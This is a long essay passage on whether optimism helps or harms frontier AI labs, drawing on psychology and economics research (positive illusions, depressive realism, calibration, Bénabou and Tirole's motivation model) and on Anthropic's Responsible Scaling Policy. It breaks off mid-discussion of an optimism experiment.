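# Do optimistic beliefs help or harm the organizations that build and secure advanced AI?

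## What optimism means and what an AI lab has to judge

Optimism is the expectation that things will go well. Psychologists have studied it as a personality trait, a forecasting error and a source of motivation, and economists have looked for its effects on investors and company founders. It can both help and harm frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their staff need some confidence to attempt problems that nobody has solved. They also decide when a possibly dangerous system is ready for the public, and confidence can lead them to release it too early.

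Optimism can both help and harm an AI company, because the same belief can sustain effort and influence decisions. Suppose the head of a safety team (the staff who study and reduce the harm a model might do) believes that a new method for catching deceptive behavior in models will very probably work by spring. That belief is a good reason to keep working on the method through a bad month, but it is also a reason to schedule the next release for spring and drop the fallback. If the team head overestimates the method's chances, the belief may still help the research but harm the release schedule.

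### The trait and the error

Psychologists call a general tendency to expect good outcomes dispositional optimism, and they treat it as a stable trait. They most often measure it with a short questionnaire, the Life Orientation Test-Revised, according to *Temporal stability of optimism and pessimism (LOT-R) over 6 years*. *Neurostructural correlates of optimism*, a brain-imaging study of late adolescents, used a version with three hopeful and three gloomy statements. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." The researchers reversed the ratings for the gloomy statements and added all six, so totals could range from 6 to 30. Psychologists still disagree about whether to combine the hopeful and gloomy statements into one score.

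None of these statements concerns a particular event, so a high score is not evidence of a mistake. For this reason, *What is unrealistic optimism?* (Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic, 2017) distinguishes the trait of optimism from the error of unrealistic optimism. An engineer with a high score may still forecast her own finishing dates accurately.

Unrealistic optimism means rating good outcomes as more likely, or bad ones as less likely, than the evidence or the actual results warrant. It is one of the positive illusions, mildly inflated views of oneself and one's future that some psychologists consider normal and useful. The error can be absolute, as when a student expects a higher grade than she gets, or it can be about how one compares with other people, as when someone wrongly thinks himself less likely to divorce than his neighbors. The same person can be optimistic in the comparative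 sense but not the absolute one. Jefferson and colleagues describe a woman who thinks she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer but still puts her own risk higher than a risk calculator would.

The evidence for the comparative version is weaker than textbooks suggest. Researchers usually ask a group of people whether some misfortune is more or less likely to happen to them than to the average person, and treat a surplus of "less likely" answers as bias. But most people can be at below-average risk. If nine people in ten face a 1% risk and the tenth faces 41%, the average is 5%, and nine of them are right to say that their risk is lower. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for similar statistical artifacts and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people even overestimated the likelihood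 of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. These findings count against one popular method of measurement, but they leave open whether people misjudge their chances in absolute terms, which matters more to a company with a deadline.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence overlaps with unrealistic optimism, and the word has caused trouble of its own. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used it for three different errors:

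- **Overestimation** is thinking one will do better than one does. A student who believes she got five quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated her score.
- **Overplacement** is thinking one is better than others when one is not. A student who guesses that hers was the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's estimate is right. Experimenters ask, for instance, how long the Nile is, and have people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.

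Overprecision is the most persistent of these. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that as few as 50% of such 90% ranges contain the truth. Overprecision isn't necessarily optimistic, since a person can also be far too sure that a disaster will happen.

Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. People overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but rank themselves too low against others, and they do the reverse on easy tasks. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves, on average, only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student on a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon.

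Moore and Healy derive this pattern from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both estimates fall between the true score and what they expected beforehand, with the estimate for others closer to the expectation. Suppose a student expects 5 out of 10 on a quiz that turns out to be very hard, and she and nearly everyone else score 2. She might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the rest, overestimating her own score while wrongly placing herself below the class. So an inflated estimate on a hard problem may come from a lack of information rather than a wish to think well of oneself. If the pattern carried over to AI, researchers would overrate their own method's chances and believe that rival labs were further ahead than they are. That is a guess based on quizzes and similar tasks,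 and lab staff may differ from students.

### A calibration example

An outsider can learn little from one hopeful forecast, but can use a long run of them to check whether the forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 80% of the events they call 80% likely come true.

Suppose a research team sets 20 milestones for the year, gives each an 80% chance, and meets 12. It expected to meet 16. A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains as a mean squared error. The score is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

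Each of the 12 milestones the team met adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the 8 it missed adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The sum is 0.48 + 5.12 = 5.60, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.28. Had the team said 60% every time instead of 80%, the sum would have been 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36 = 4.80, and the score 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the team's 20-point overestimate (0.2²). A person who knew nothing about the project and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the team did with its inside knowledge.

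A team can fall short of its forecasts through bad luck. If each of 20 milestones really had an 80% chance of being met, and the milestones were independent, the team would still meet 12 or fewer about 3% of the time. With only five milestones, it would meet three or fewer about a quarter of the time. Milestones within one project are seldom independent, since one late delivery of chips can delay six of them, so a bad year is even weaker evidence that the team was too optimistic.

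Calibration is also only part of what a manager needs. A team that gives each of 20 milestones a 60% chance and meets 12 is calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which milestones are in danger. Another team might give ten milestones a 90% chance and meet nine, then give the other ten a 30% chance and meet three. It would also meet 12 of 20, and its Brier score would be 0.15.

### Hopeful and right, hopeful and wrong

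A hopeful forecast can be accurate. A researcher who studies the evidence and concludes that advanced AI will be fairly easy to control is an optimist in the ordinary sense, but the conclusion shows bias only if it fits the evidence poorly.

A good result does not show that the belief behind it was accurate. In an example from Jefferson and colleagues, a man who thinks he has a 1 in 2 chance of throwing a six with a die is wrong even if he throws one. They also describe a man whose actuarial risk of a heart attack is 60% but who believes it is 30%. The belief keeps him calm, which lowers his real risk to 50%. His optimism has helped him, but his estimate is still 20 points too low. The research team might be in the same position. Its belief in the 80% figure may have raised its results from 10 milestones to 12, but anyone who planned around 16 would still have come up short.

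Bias can also show in how people revise their beliefs after news. In experiments that Jefferson and colleagues review, people estimated their own risk of various misfortunes, learned the true average rates, and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more when the news was good than when it was bad. Critics objected that the experimenters could not tell good news from bad without knowing what average each person had expected. Later experimenters asked for that expectation first and still found the same pattern. A lab manager would show the same bias by bringing a completion date forward after one good result but leaving it unchanged after a bad one.

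### Hope and resolve

Hope requires much less evidence than optimism does. In the standard philosophical account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), hoping for something means wanting it and believing it is possible. Nearly all philosophers who write about hope set no minimum probability, so a patient can hope for a cure that she does not expect.

Hope takes more than wanting an outcome and thinking it possible, because two people can want the same outcome and give it the same slim chance, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Philosophers disagree about what else hope involves. Philip Pettit argues that the hopeful person acts as if the outcome had a good chance, whatever she believes. Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people do not usually describe themselves that way. In her view, they take the odds as they are and consider them good enough to try.

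Martin's version of optimism is close to resolve, a settled decision to keep working at something. It doesn't require overestimating the chance of success. A researcher may think a safety method has a 10% chance of working and still spend two years on it, because success would be worth far more than ten times the effort. But it would be a mistake for the company to plan a release that depends on the method working.

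The philosopher Owen Flanagan has argued, roughly, that the whole literature on unrealistic optimism mistakes hope for belief. In his view, people who say that they will never divorce are voicing a "can do" attitude. If so, the puzzle of how a false belief can be good for someone would mostly go away. Jefferson and colleagues reply that people act on optimistic statements as they act on beliefs, for example when they go without health insurance, start firms or trade shares. The reply seems right to me about money and insurance, and it suggests a practical test for a lab.

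A manager keeps a fallback if they only hope that a method will work, but not if they believe it will.

### What a frontier lab has to judge

Five judgments recur in a frontier lab's work, and different people make them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, illustrates several of them.

Researchers constantly judge whether ideas will work, often at modest cost. When they are wrong, they usually find out from an experiment within weeks or months.

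Leaders, with advice from researchers, judge how fast models will improve. Anthropic's policy ties some of its most demanding precautions to that judgment. One trigger would be for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with the automation of research as a plausible main cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year would bring about an 81-fold gain. Because an expectation is enough, a forecast alone can trigger the precautions, and a forecast that is too low can delay them.

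The safety team judges whether a protective method will be ready in time. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety and security goals that it describes as "ambitious, yet achievable," and grades its own progress in public. In April 2026 it reported meeting two of these goals by launching a set of unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It is much harder to forecast whether a project will produce a working defense than whether it will launch, because the company decides whether to launch it.

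A lab's leaders judge whether a model is safe to release, informed by the safety team. Anthropic explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, including whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. The case for going ahead sometimes rests partly on marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what other developers already cause. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management, must then approve the report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

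The security team protects models and systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, and it has to judge whether defenses will hold. Much of its work concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for protection against people with basic training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, but it offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers." For AI that can automate research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that apply even to a company's own chief executive.

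These judgments differ in how quickly anyone learns they were wrong. A failed experiment is obvious. A thief may copy model weights without anyone noticing, and a release that causes no harm for a year may have been safe or lucky. The 20-milestone exercise works well for research ideas and schedules but poorly for release and security decisions.

### Capabilities, safety and one's own lab

Someone called an AI optimist may hold any of three beliefs. Optimists about capabilities expect that models will soon be able to do much more. Optimists about safety expect that people will keep those models under control. Optimists about their own lab believe it will do better than its rivals, either in building models or in handling them responsibly.

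A person can hold any of these without the others. Someone may expect very fast progress and doubt that safety work will keep up, so that fast progress is bad news to them because it leaves the safety team less time. Someone else may think control will be easy mainly because they expect slow progress. A chief executive may think AI is very dangerous and still believe that her own company is the least likely to cause a disaster, just as the woman in the breast cancer example overestimated her risk and still thought it was lower than other women's.

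How a lab compares itself with rivals affects major decisions, such as whether to pause development. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, the least careful companies would end up leading the field, and the responsible ones could no longer do their safety research. A lab that uses this argument to justify continuing has to believe that it is one of the responsible developers. It may be right, but the staff of every lab can believe that theirs is the safest, even though at most one lab can be.

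## Whether healthy minds are biased and depressed minds accurate

The evidence doesn't support the idea that an organization must choose between cheerful staff and accurate ones, and it comes almost entirely from students, patients and surveys of the public. The idea combines two claims from psychology. One influential school holds that flattering errors about oneself are normal and good for the people who make them. For example, if the staff of several labs each believe that theirs is the safest, most of them are wrong. The other claim, a hypothesis called depressive realism, is that depressed people judge themselves and their control over events more accurately than others do.

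### The case for positive illusions

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists who wrote about mental health assumed that a healthy person sees the world accurately. Taylor and Brown disputed this in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), a review of many experiments and surveys. They argued that most people hold three positive illusions and are better off for them.

One illusion is an inflated view of oneself. People say that flattering adjectives fit them better than they fit the average person, and most drivers think they drive better than others. In one study from the review, observers watched students carry out a group task and rated how friendly, warm and assertive each one was. The students rated themselves higher than the observers did. Another illusion is an exaggerated sense of control. People think they have more influence over dice when they throw the dice themselves. The last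 is unrealistic optimism, which Taylor and Brown paraphrase as "The future will be great, especially for me." People think they are more likely than their peers to have a good salary or a gifted child, and less likely to have a car accident.

People show the same favoritism toward their friends and groups. Even when experimenters divide strangers into groups almost arbitrarily, the members rate their own group above the others.

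Taylor and Brown then asked whether the illusions go with the usual marks of mental health other than accuracy. Happiness was the easiest to link to them, since people who think well of themselves, feel in control and expect a good future also report being happier. Most of this evidence is correlational, but in one experiment researchers led some participants to credit a success to themselves and blame a failure on the task. Those participants felt better after succeeding, and less bad after failing, than participants led to do the opposite.

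The argument that illusions help people care for others was less direct. Illusions may put people in a good mood, and people in a good mood are more willing to help strangers and to cooperate in bargaining. For productive work, Taylor and Brown relied mainly on the claim that people who expect to succeed persist, working longer and harder. They thought persistence would bring success more often than giving up would.

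Taylor and Brown proposed reasons why illusions last even when the facts contradict them. People seldom criticize their acquaintances, and they soften the criticism when they do. The person criticized tends to doubt or forget it. People may also admit to a few "pockets of incompetence," such as tennis or household finances, which makes the rest of their self-image more believable. Taylor and Brown thought that illusions helped most in adversity. Many women with breast cancer believed they could personally keep the disease from returning, even when a recurrence was likely, and those who believed this had adjusted better to their illness.

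### Objections and a reply

Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, reviewed the logic and evidence, added newer studies, and concluded that the thesis "remains unproven." One of their objections was that many of the supposed illusions might be true. Students at elite universities may be right to think they are better than most people at many things. People also choose the standards they judge themselves by. If a cautious driver thinks good driving means caution and a fast driver thinks it means quick reflexes, both may be above average by their own standards.

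Most people can be better than average, just as nine people in ten can have a below-average risk of some misfortune, so Taylor and Brown were wrong to call it logically impossible. *The Better-Than-Average Effect Is Observed Because "Average" Is Often Construed as Below-Median Ability* reports that people often take "average ability" to mean something below the middle of the range, so someone exactly in the middle can truthfully claim to be better than average. The tendency to rate oneself above average is strongest for traits that are subjective, abstract or moral, according to *On being better than average in values*. "Responsible," as in "responsible AI developer," is all three, and there is no agreed test for whether a lab's staff have rated themselves too highly on it.

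Critics therefore looked for a better standard than the average person, and several used observers. *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality* (Colvin et al., 1995) reports three studies that compared participants' descriptions of their own personalities with descriptions by trained examiners or friends. People who described themselves more favorably than the observers did had poorer social skills and were less well adjusted. Taylor et al. (2003) list other studies from the 1990s with similar results.

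Taylor and Brown had already answered the first round of criticism in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994). They said they were defending only moderate illusions, that extreme ones might well do harm, and that it was still an open question whether a person needs any illusions to be healthy. They also pointed out that students rate themselves above others at their own university, and patients rate themselves above others with the same disease, so the pattern isn't limited to privileged students comparing themselves with the public.

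Their most striking evidence came from a study of men at risk of AIDS, published in 1992, when there was no effective treatment. Men who knew they had HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who knew they did not. It is hard to see how this optimism could be accurate. The optimists nevertheless coped better and did more to look after their health, so in this case an illusion went together with precaution. The study can't show that optimism caused the healthy habits, since men who took good care of themselves also had more reason for hope.

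Taylor and Brown agreed that the evidence for depressive realism was mixed, but said their thesis did not depend on it. Even if depressed people's views were as distorted as everyone else's, that would hardly show that mental health requires accuracy.

### A high opinion and an inflated one

Both sides had trouble with measurement. Psychologists often measured self-enhancement, the tendency to hold an unrealistically positive view of oneself, by subtracting a test score or an observer's rating from a person's self-rating. They then checked whether people with a larger difference were happier. This method can produce a correlation even when overestimating oneself has no effect on happiness.

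In an invented example, four people estimate their own IQ and then take a test. Their happiness depends only on how highly they think of themselves.

| Person | Own estimate | Test score | Overestimate | Happiness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 120 | 120 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben | 120 | 100 | +20 | 8 |
| Carla | 100 | 120 | −20 | 6 |
| Dev | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |

Ben overestimates himself and scores 8 for happiness. Ana and Dev see themselves accurately and score 8 and 6. Carla underestimates herself and scores 6. Ana is as happy as Ben, and her high opinion of herself is correct. A researcher might still conclude that illusions make people happy, because the correlation between overestimation and happiness is about 0.7.

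Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, proposed a way to tell the two apart. They fit the equation

H = β₀ + β₁S + β₂T + e

where H is happiness, S is the self-rating, T is the test score and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β₁ gives the difference in happiness between people of equal ability who rate themselves differently. The coefficient β₂ gives the difference between people who rate themselves equally but differ in ability. If overestimating oneself goes with happiness, β₁ must be positive and β₂ must be negative. In other words, of two people with the same high opinion of themselves, the less able one has to be happier. In the example β₁ is 0.1 and β₂ is zero, so the illusion contributes nothing.

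Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf argued in 2017 that this demanding test inherits the faults of the old subtraction method. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues replied in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement* (2018) that their critics had examined only whether β₁ is larger than β₂. That can be true when both are positive, which would mean that people are happier for being able as well as for thinking they are able. The test also requires β₂ to be negative, which rules this case out. The reply seems algebraically sound, but Krueger and his co-authors also questioned whether self-enhancement should be defined as a gap between self-rating and test score. They preferred to count only people who think they are above average when they are below it.

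Humberg and colleagues applied the test to three studies of intellectual ability, with 566 participants in all, and concluded that many reported effects of self-enhancement were really effects of a positive self-view. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) later compared six hypotheses in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, using five studies and 2,823 people. They measured participants' reasoning or vocabulary, asked how good the participants thought they were, and recorded six indicators of how well they felt and got along with others. Simply having a positive self-view best predicted most of the indicators, though overestimation had a few specific effects of its own. The evidence generally went against both the idea that accurate self-knowledge is best for people and the idea that slightly overestimating oneself is best.

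Joyce He and Stéphane Côté of the University of Toronto ran a similar test of five competing views, including one favoring accurate self-insight and one favoring a slight margin of illusion. Their results supported none of them, according to *Self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019), an article in the university's student newspaper, The Varsity.

### What remains of the benefit

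The broadest evidence in favor of positive illusions is a meta-analysis by Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, which pooled results from 299 samples with 126,916 people. People who scored higher on self-enhancement reported greater well-being. The correlation was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in well-being between people. The link was about the same in American and East Asian samples. It was also about the same for people facing illness or other adversity, though Taylor and Brown had expected an extra benefit in hard times.

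One objection to these results, raised on Replication Index, a blog critical of much psychological research, is that people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire may also do so on the next. Self-flattering answers don't fully explain the results, though. Dufner and colleagues had already looked separately at studies in which other people judged participants' well-being. The correlation fell to 0.12 in those studies, but was 0.25 in six studies with mental health experts as judges. In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement also predicted later well-being after the researchers accounted for initial well-being.

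Dufner and colleagues also found a flaw in some of the studies that had counted against Taylor and Brown. These studies measured self-enhancement by subtracting the ratings of friends or other observers from people's ratings of themselves, and then used observers again to judge well-being. But friends who have a poor general impression of someone also tend to judge that person less happy. If two people each give themselves 7 out of 10 for leadership, and their friends give one a 7 and the other a 4, the one with the 4 will appear both self-enhancing and unhappy, although the two think equally well of themselves. The three studies that used this method were the only group in which self-enhancement went with lower well-being, with a correlation of −0.17.

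That supports Taylor and Brown, but subtraction can also mislead in their favor. Dufner and colleagues found nearly the same correlation, 0.20, in the studies that checked self-ratings against an outside benchmark, and inferred that self-enhancement rather than real ability was responsible. The benchmark makes real ability an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the inflated part of the self-view is responsible, because a study of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev would have passed the same check. Dufner is also a co-author of the Humberg papers, and the two sets of findings are consistent if people benefit from thinking well of themselves whether or not they are right.

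The social effects were mixed. Strangers liked self-enhancers slightly more, with a correlation of 0.11, but people who had met them before did not. Those who overrated their competence and assertiveness were seen as more dominant and better suited to leadership, but also as less warm and trustworthy. The favorable effect was again clearest among strangers, which is a reason for caution when a board interviews a confident candidate it has never worked with.

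### Eighteen years of financial expectations

An opinion about one's vocabulary rarely has consequences, but people act on their expectations about money, and those with accurate expectations have fared better. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (de Meza and Dawson, 2020) used a representative British panel of 1,601 people who had answered questions every year for 18 years. It compared what each person expected to happen to their finances with what they later reported. People counted as optimists if they expected to do better than they did, and as pessimists if they expected to do worse.

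De Meza and Dawson report that long-run well-being was 21.8% lower among the strongest pessimists than among realists, and 13.5% lower among the strongest optimists. Pessimists also had 37% more difficulty coping than realists, and optimists 12% more, according to Florida Tech's short broadcast summary, *Half Glass Full, Empty, or Neither?*

Luck does not seem to explain these results. Bad luck could make people both unhappy and seemingly optimistic on this measure, if their finances kept getting worse than anyone could have foreseen. But then the pessimists, whose finances kept turning out better than they had expected, should have felt best, and they felt worst. De Meza and Dawson suggest that mistaken expectations do harm through bad decisions and through emotions such as disappointment and dread.

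In a University of Bath statement, *Time to get real on the power of positive thinking*, the researchers extended the idea to Covid-19, saying that optimists would underrate their risk and take too few precautions, while pessimists might never leave the house. This was conjecture, because they had studied household finances, not infection.

The British result and the ability tests conflict less than they appear to, because the beliefs they measure have different practical consequences. People don't have to base an annual budget on how well they think they reason, but a forecast of next year's income, like a forecast of when a safety method will be ready, leads to commitments that someone must later meet.

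### The button and the light

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson began the case for depressive realism with *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979). They used a depression questionnaire to select 144 depressed and 144 nondepressed undergraduates, and ran four experiments with a button and a green light.

In each of 40 rounds, a student chose whether to press the button, and then the light either came on or stayed off. The experimenters had set in advance the chance of the light coming on after a press and the chance of it coming on without one. The student's true control was the difference between the two. A student had 50 points of control if the light came on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time otherwise, and none if it came on 75% of the time either way. At the end, each student rated their control from 0 to 100.

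In the version with no control, a student who pressed the button in 20 of the 40 rounds would see the light come on after about 15 presses, and could easily feel in charge of it. To realize that the button had no effect, the student also had to notice that the light came on in about 15 of the 20 rounds without a press.

When students had some control and no money was at stake, both groups judged their control well. When the button did nothing, nondepressed students thought they had control if the light came on often, or if they won money when it did. Depressed students' judgments were nearly accurate. In the last experiment, students had real control and some stood to lose money. Among those, the nondepressed students underestimated their influence, as if to avoid blame for a bad result, while the depressed students again judged it accurately.

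Alloy and Abramson showed that mildly depressed undergraduates could tell when a button did not work. Popular accounts turned this narrow finding into the claim that depressed people see the world as it is. Alloy and Abramson also ran experiments in which students had real control, and the results are evidence against the explanation that their depressed students always assumed the worst. A person who did that would look accurate in any experiment where the right answer is "no control."

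### Later tests of depressive realism

The effect did not always hold when researchers changed the setting. In 1985 Victor Benassi and Heike Mahler repeated the task with an observer in the room, and this time the depressed students thought they had more control than the nondepressed students did. Dobson and Franche reviewed the literature in 1989 and found support for depressive realism, but less in studies that were more like ordinary life.

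Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants in *Depressive Realism* (2012). Depressed people showed less optimistic bias than nondepressed people, by 0.07 standard deviations (d = −0.07). If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less optimistically biased than a randomly chosen nondepressed person about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. On average, both groups were biased toward optimism, depressed people mildly (d = 0.14) and nondepressed people more so (d = 0.29).

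The effect was smaller in better studies. It was −0.03 when researchers could compare judgments with an objective standard and −0.15 when they could not. Without such a standard, a researcher can see only that one group's answers are gloomier or more balanced, and has to assume that balanced answers are accurate.

In 2022 Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues published a new test, *Sadder ≠ Wiser*. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 246 people online and 134 students. Each participant played 40 rounds of one of three versions of the button-and-light task. In two versions the button did nothing, and the light came on a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. In the third, participants had some control over the light. Participants also estimated their own scores on an intelligence test so that the researchers could check for overconfidence.

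Dev and colleagues found no sign that people with more symptoms of depression judged their control more accurately. In the online sample, these people overestimated their control more, if anything. The study also found no link between depression and overconfidence. A single replication with 380 people can't rule out an effect as small as Moore and Fresco's, but such an effect would be too small to help decide whose judgment to trust.

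The most relevant study for an organization that depends on forecasts may be one in which Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz asked people to predict results in the 2010 football World Cup. The more depressed forecasters were less accurate, mainly because they paid too little attention to base rates, the frequencies with which such results normally occur, and so gave unlikely results too high a probability. Football is a narrow subject, but unlike the light task, this study tested forecasts of events in the world.

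### From students and patients to organizations

Neither literature shows that people must be gloomy to judge accurately or mistaken to be healthy. A lab that wants a realistic release date has no reason to favor the estimates of its unhappiest employees, and a record of past forecasts is a better guide. Managers also don't need to hide bad results from researchers to protect morale. The studies suggest that people benefit from thinking well of themselves, and a capable researcher can do that while knowing how far behind schedule the project is.

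These findings apply only partly to companies. None of these researchers studied AI lab staff or groups making a decision together. Most measured how the believer felt or how well other people liked the believer. A false belief can make its holder happier and still be a bad basis for a decision whose harms would fall on other people, as is usual when a company releases a product.

Patients are also a poor model because a woman who wrongly believes she can keep her cancer from returning may lose little if she continues treatment, whereas a security team that wrongly believes it can keep intruders out may neglect the work that would have kept them out. In 1988, Taylor and Brown listed possible harms of illusions, including ignoring real risks, persisting at hopeless tasks and failing to prepare for a flood or an earthquake. They added that other motives might offset such harms. For example,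 someone who underrates the risk of cancer might still stop smoking to feel in control. Companies may have offsetting motives too, such as fear of lawsuits, but nobody has shown that these are strong enough.

Their account of how illusions survive probably applies well to companies. If acquaintances soften criticism to spare one another's feelings, employees have even more reason to soften it for the person who sets their pay. A chief executive who is not unusually vain may still have an inflated picture of the company because employees understate bad news.

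Taylor and Brown also noted in their 1994 reply that illusions vary with timing. In experiments by Gollwitzer and Kinney, people had modest illusions of control while weighing a decision and much larger ones once they turned to carrying it out. People whom the experimenters had put in neither frame of mind resembled those carrying out a decision. If employees are like these participants, a manager who asks for a forecast mid-project will hear a more optimistic one than the same people would have given while deciding whether to begin.

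## How optimism changes effort and performance

Experiments partly support Taylor and Brown's claim that illusions make people more productive by keeping them at a task longer. When researchers raise people's expectations, people persist longer, but their performance improves little. Optimism should therefore help most where extra effort decides the result. Its value also depends on who bears the consequences when the effort fails. The evidence comes from economic theory and from studies of students, job seekers and paid online participants, so applying it to AI labs takes some guesswork.

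### When a false belief is useful

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Bénabou and Tirole worked out when a person can gain by overrating their own chances. They concentrated on willpower, though they accepted that people also enjoy thinking well of themselves and that believing in oneself makes it easier to convince others.

People give extra weight to whatever is immediate. If a project demands effort today and pays off next year, it looks less attractive on the day of starting than it did when the person planned it, so people put off work that they had rightly judged worthwhile. In a simplified version of the model, a person starts a project only if

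β × θ × V ≥ c

where θ is the believed chance of success, V is the value of the prize, c is the cost of the effort, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. By the person's own long-run standards, the project is worth doing if the true chance of success times V is at least c.

Suppose the value of the prize is 100, the burden of the effort is 30 and β is 0.6. The project is worth doing if its chance of success is at least 30%, but the person starts only if they think the chance is at least 50%, because 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. A project with a 40% chance would bring an average net gain of 10, but on the day of starting, its reward feels like only 24, so the person doesn't start. If they wrongly believed that the chance was 60%, the reward would feel like 36 and they would start.

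Adding 20 points to every estimate corrects the fault exactly, because the person then takes on projects with a true chance of 30% or more. Adding 30 points goes too far, because the person also takes on projects with a 20% chance, which lose 10 on average.

The right amount of error depends on how much effort a project takes. If it took only 10 units of effort, an error of about 7 points would be enough, and if it took 50, the person would need 33. Someone who always adds 20 points will start easy projects that have no chance of success and still avoid some demanding ones that are worth doing. A person who already gives later rewards their full weight (β = 1) gains nothing from overrating their chances.

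### When failure harms other people

The person in this example bears the whole loss from failing. Suppose instead that a failure also makes outsiders lose 50. The project's average value for everyone combined is then 100θ − 30 − 50(1 − θ), or 150θ − 80, where θ is the true chance of success. This is positive only if θ is above about 53%. A person who ignores the outsiders still starts at 50%, which is slightly too low, so any optimism makes the average result worse. With 20 points of optimism, they would start a project with a 30% chance of success, and the average combined loss would be 35.

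The result depends on the size of the harm and how much the person cares about it. If failure cost outsiders less than 40, a little optimism would still help, because the person's procrastination would outweigh their neglect of others. Optimism could also help someone who treated the outsiders' loss of 50 as their own and discounted it like the prize. That person would act only if they saw at least a 67% chance of success, and overrating their chances by 13 points would bring them to the right threshold.

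The argument that mistaken optimism can be useful is therefore weakest for people who benefit from success while others bear the harm from failure. A researcher who spends a year on a bad idea mostly harms their own lab, but a lab that releases a dangerous model also harms people who had no say in the decision.

### Protecting a belief from evidence

An inflated belief is hard to keep if evidence contradicts it, and Bénabou and Tirole show that a person with weak willpower may sensibly prefer not to look at the evidence. In an example with the same prize, cost and β, and no harm to outsiders, a researcher thinks her method is equally likely to have an 80% or a 40% chance of success. She could find out which with a quick test. If she skips the test, she believes the chance is 60%, starts work and gains 30 on average. If she takes it and learns that the chance is 40%, she will put off a project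 that was still worth doing, so her average gain with the test is only 25.

Suppose instead that the chance of success is either 90% or 10%. Without the test, she believes it is 50%, starts the project, and gains 20 on average. With the test, she gains 30 on average, because she can avoid a project that would lose 20 on average. Ignorance helped in the first case only because the project was worth doing even if the test result was bad. An early test of a safety method is more like the second case if a poor method could waste years or falsely reassure a lab.

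Bénabou and Tirole also prove that if someone would avoid information to protect their confidence, anyone who starts out more confident would avoid it too, because they have more to lose. On this account, the most confident person on a project may be the least willing to run a test that could end it.

People can also protect a belief by forgetting bad news or avoiding reminders of it. But most people are at least vaguely aware that they do this, so they learn to distrust their good memories too. Bénabou and Tirole compare such a person to "a ruler whose entourage dares not bring him bad news," who cannot enjoy a real success because he would have heard the same report after a failure. They conclude that self-deception can help people when tasks are very hard and willpower is weak, but can only hurt them when tasks are moderately hard and willpower is fairly good.

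Confidence can even reduce effort when the reward is pass-fail. A student who is sure of passing an exam may stop studying. Some people understate their own chances to prevent this, which psychologists call defensive pessimism.

The model explains why people might start more projects or stay with them longer. It doesn't explain why they would do better work, because it treats the chance of success as fixed once a person makes the effort. Experiments are needed to test whether optimism also raises that chance.

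### Optimism and test scores

Confident people often do well, but many are confident because they are able. To separate the effects of confidence and ability, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, changed people's expectations at random and measured the results.

In one experiment, 102 people guessed the ages of five strangers from photographs as practice. The researchers then told each person to expect to get either 70% or 30% of the answers right on the real test, regardless of their practice score. The real test had ten photographs, and a guess counted as correct if it was within three years of the stranger's true age. Each correct answer gave the person a chance to win $50.

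The feedback led one group to expect to get 66% right and the other 44%. They actually scored 42.7% and 39.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Another 48 people could win money by predicting these scores accurately. They knew that the researchers had divided the groups at random, and they predicted 60.7% and 46.5%.

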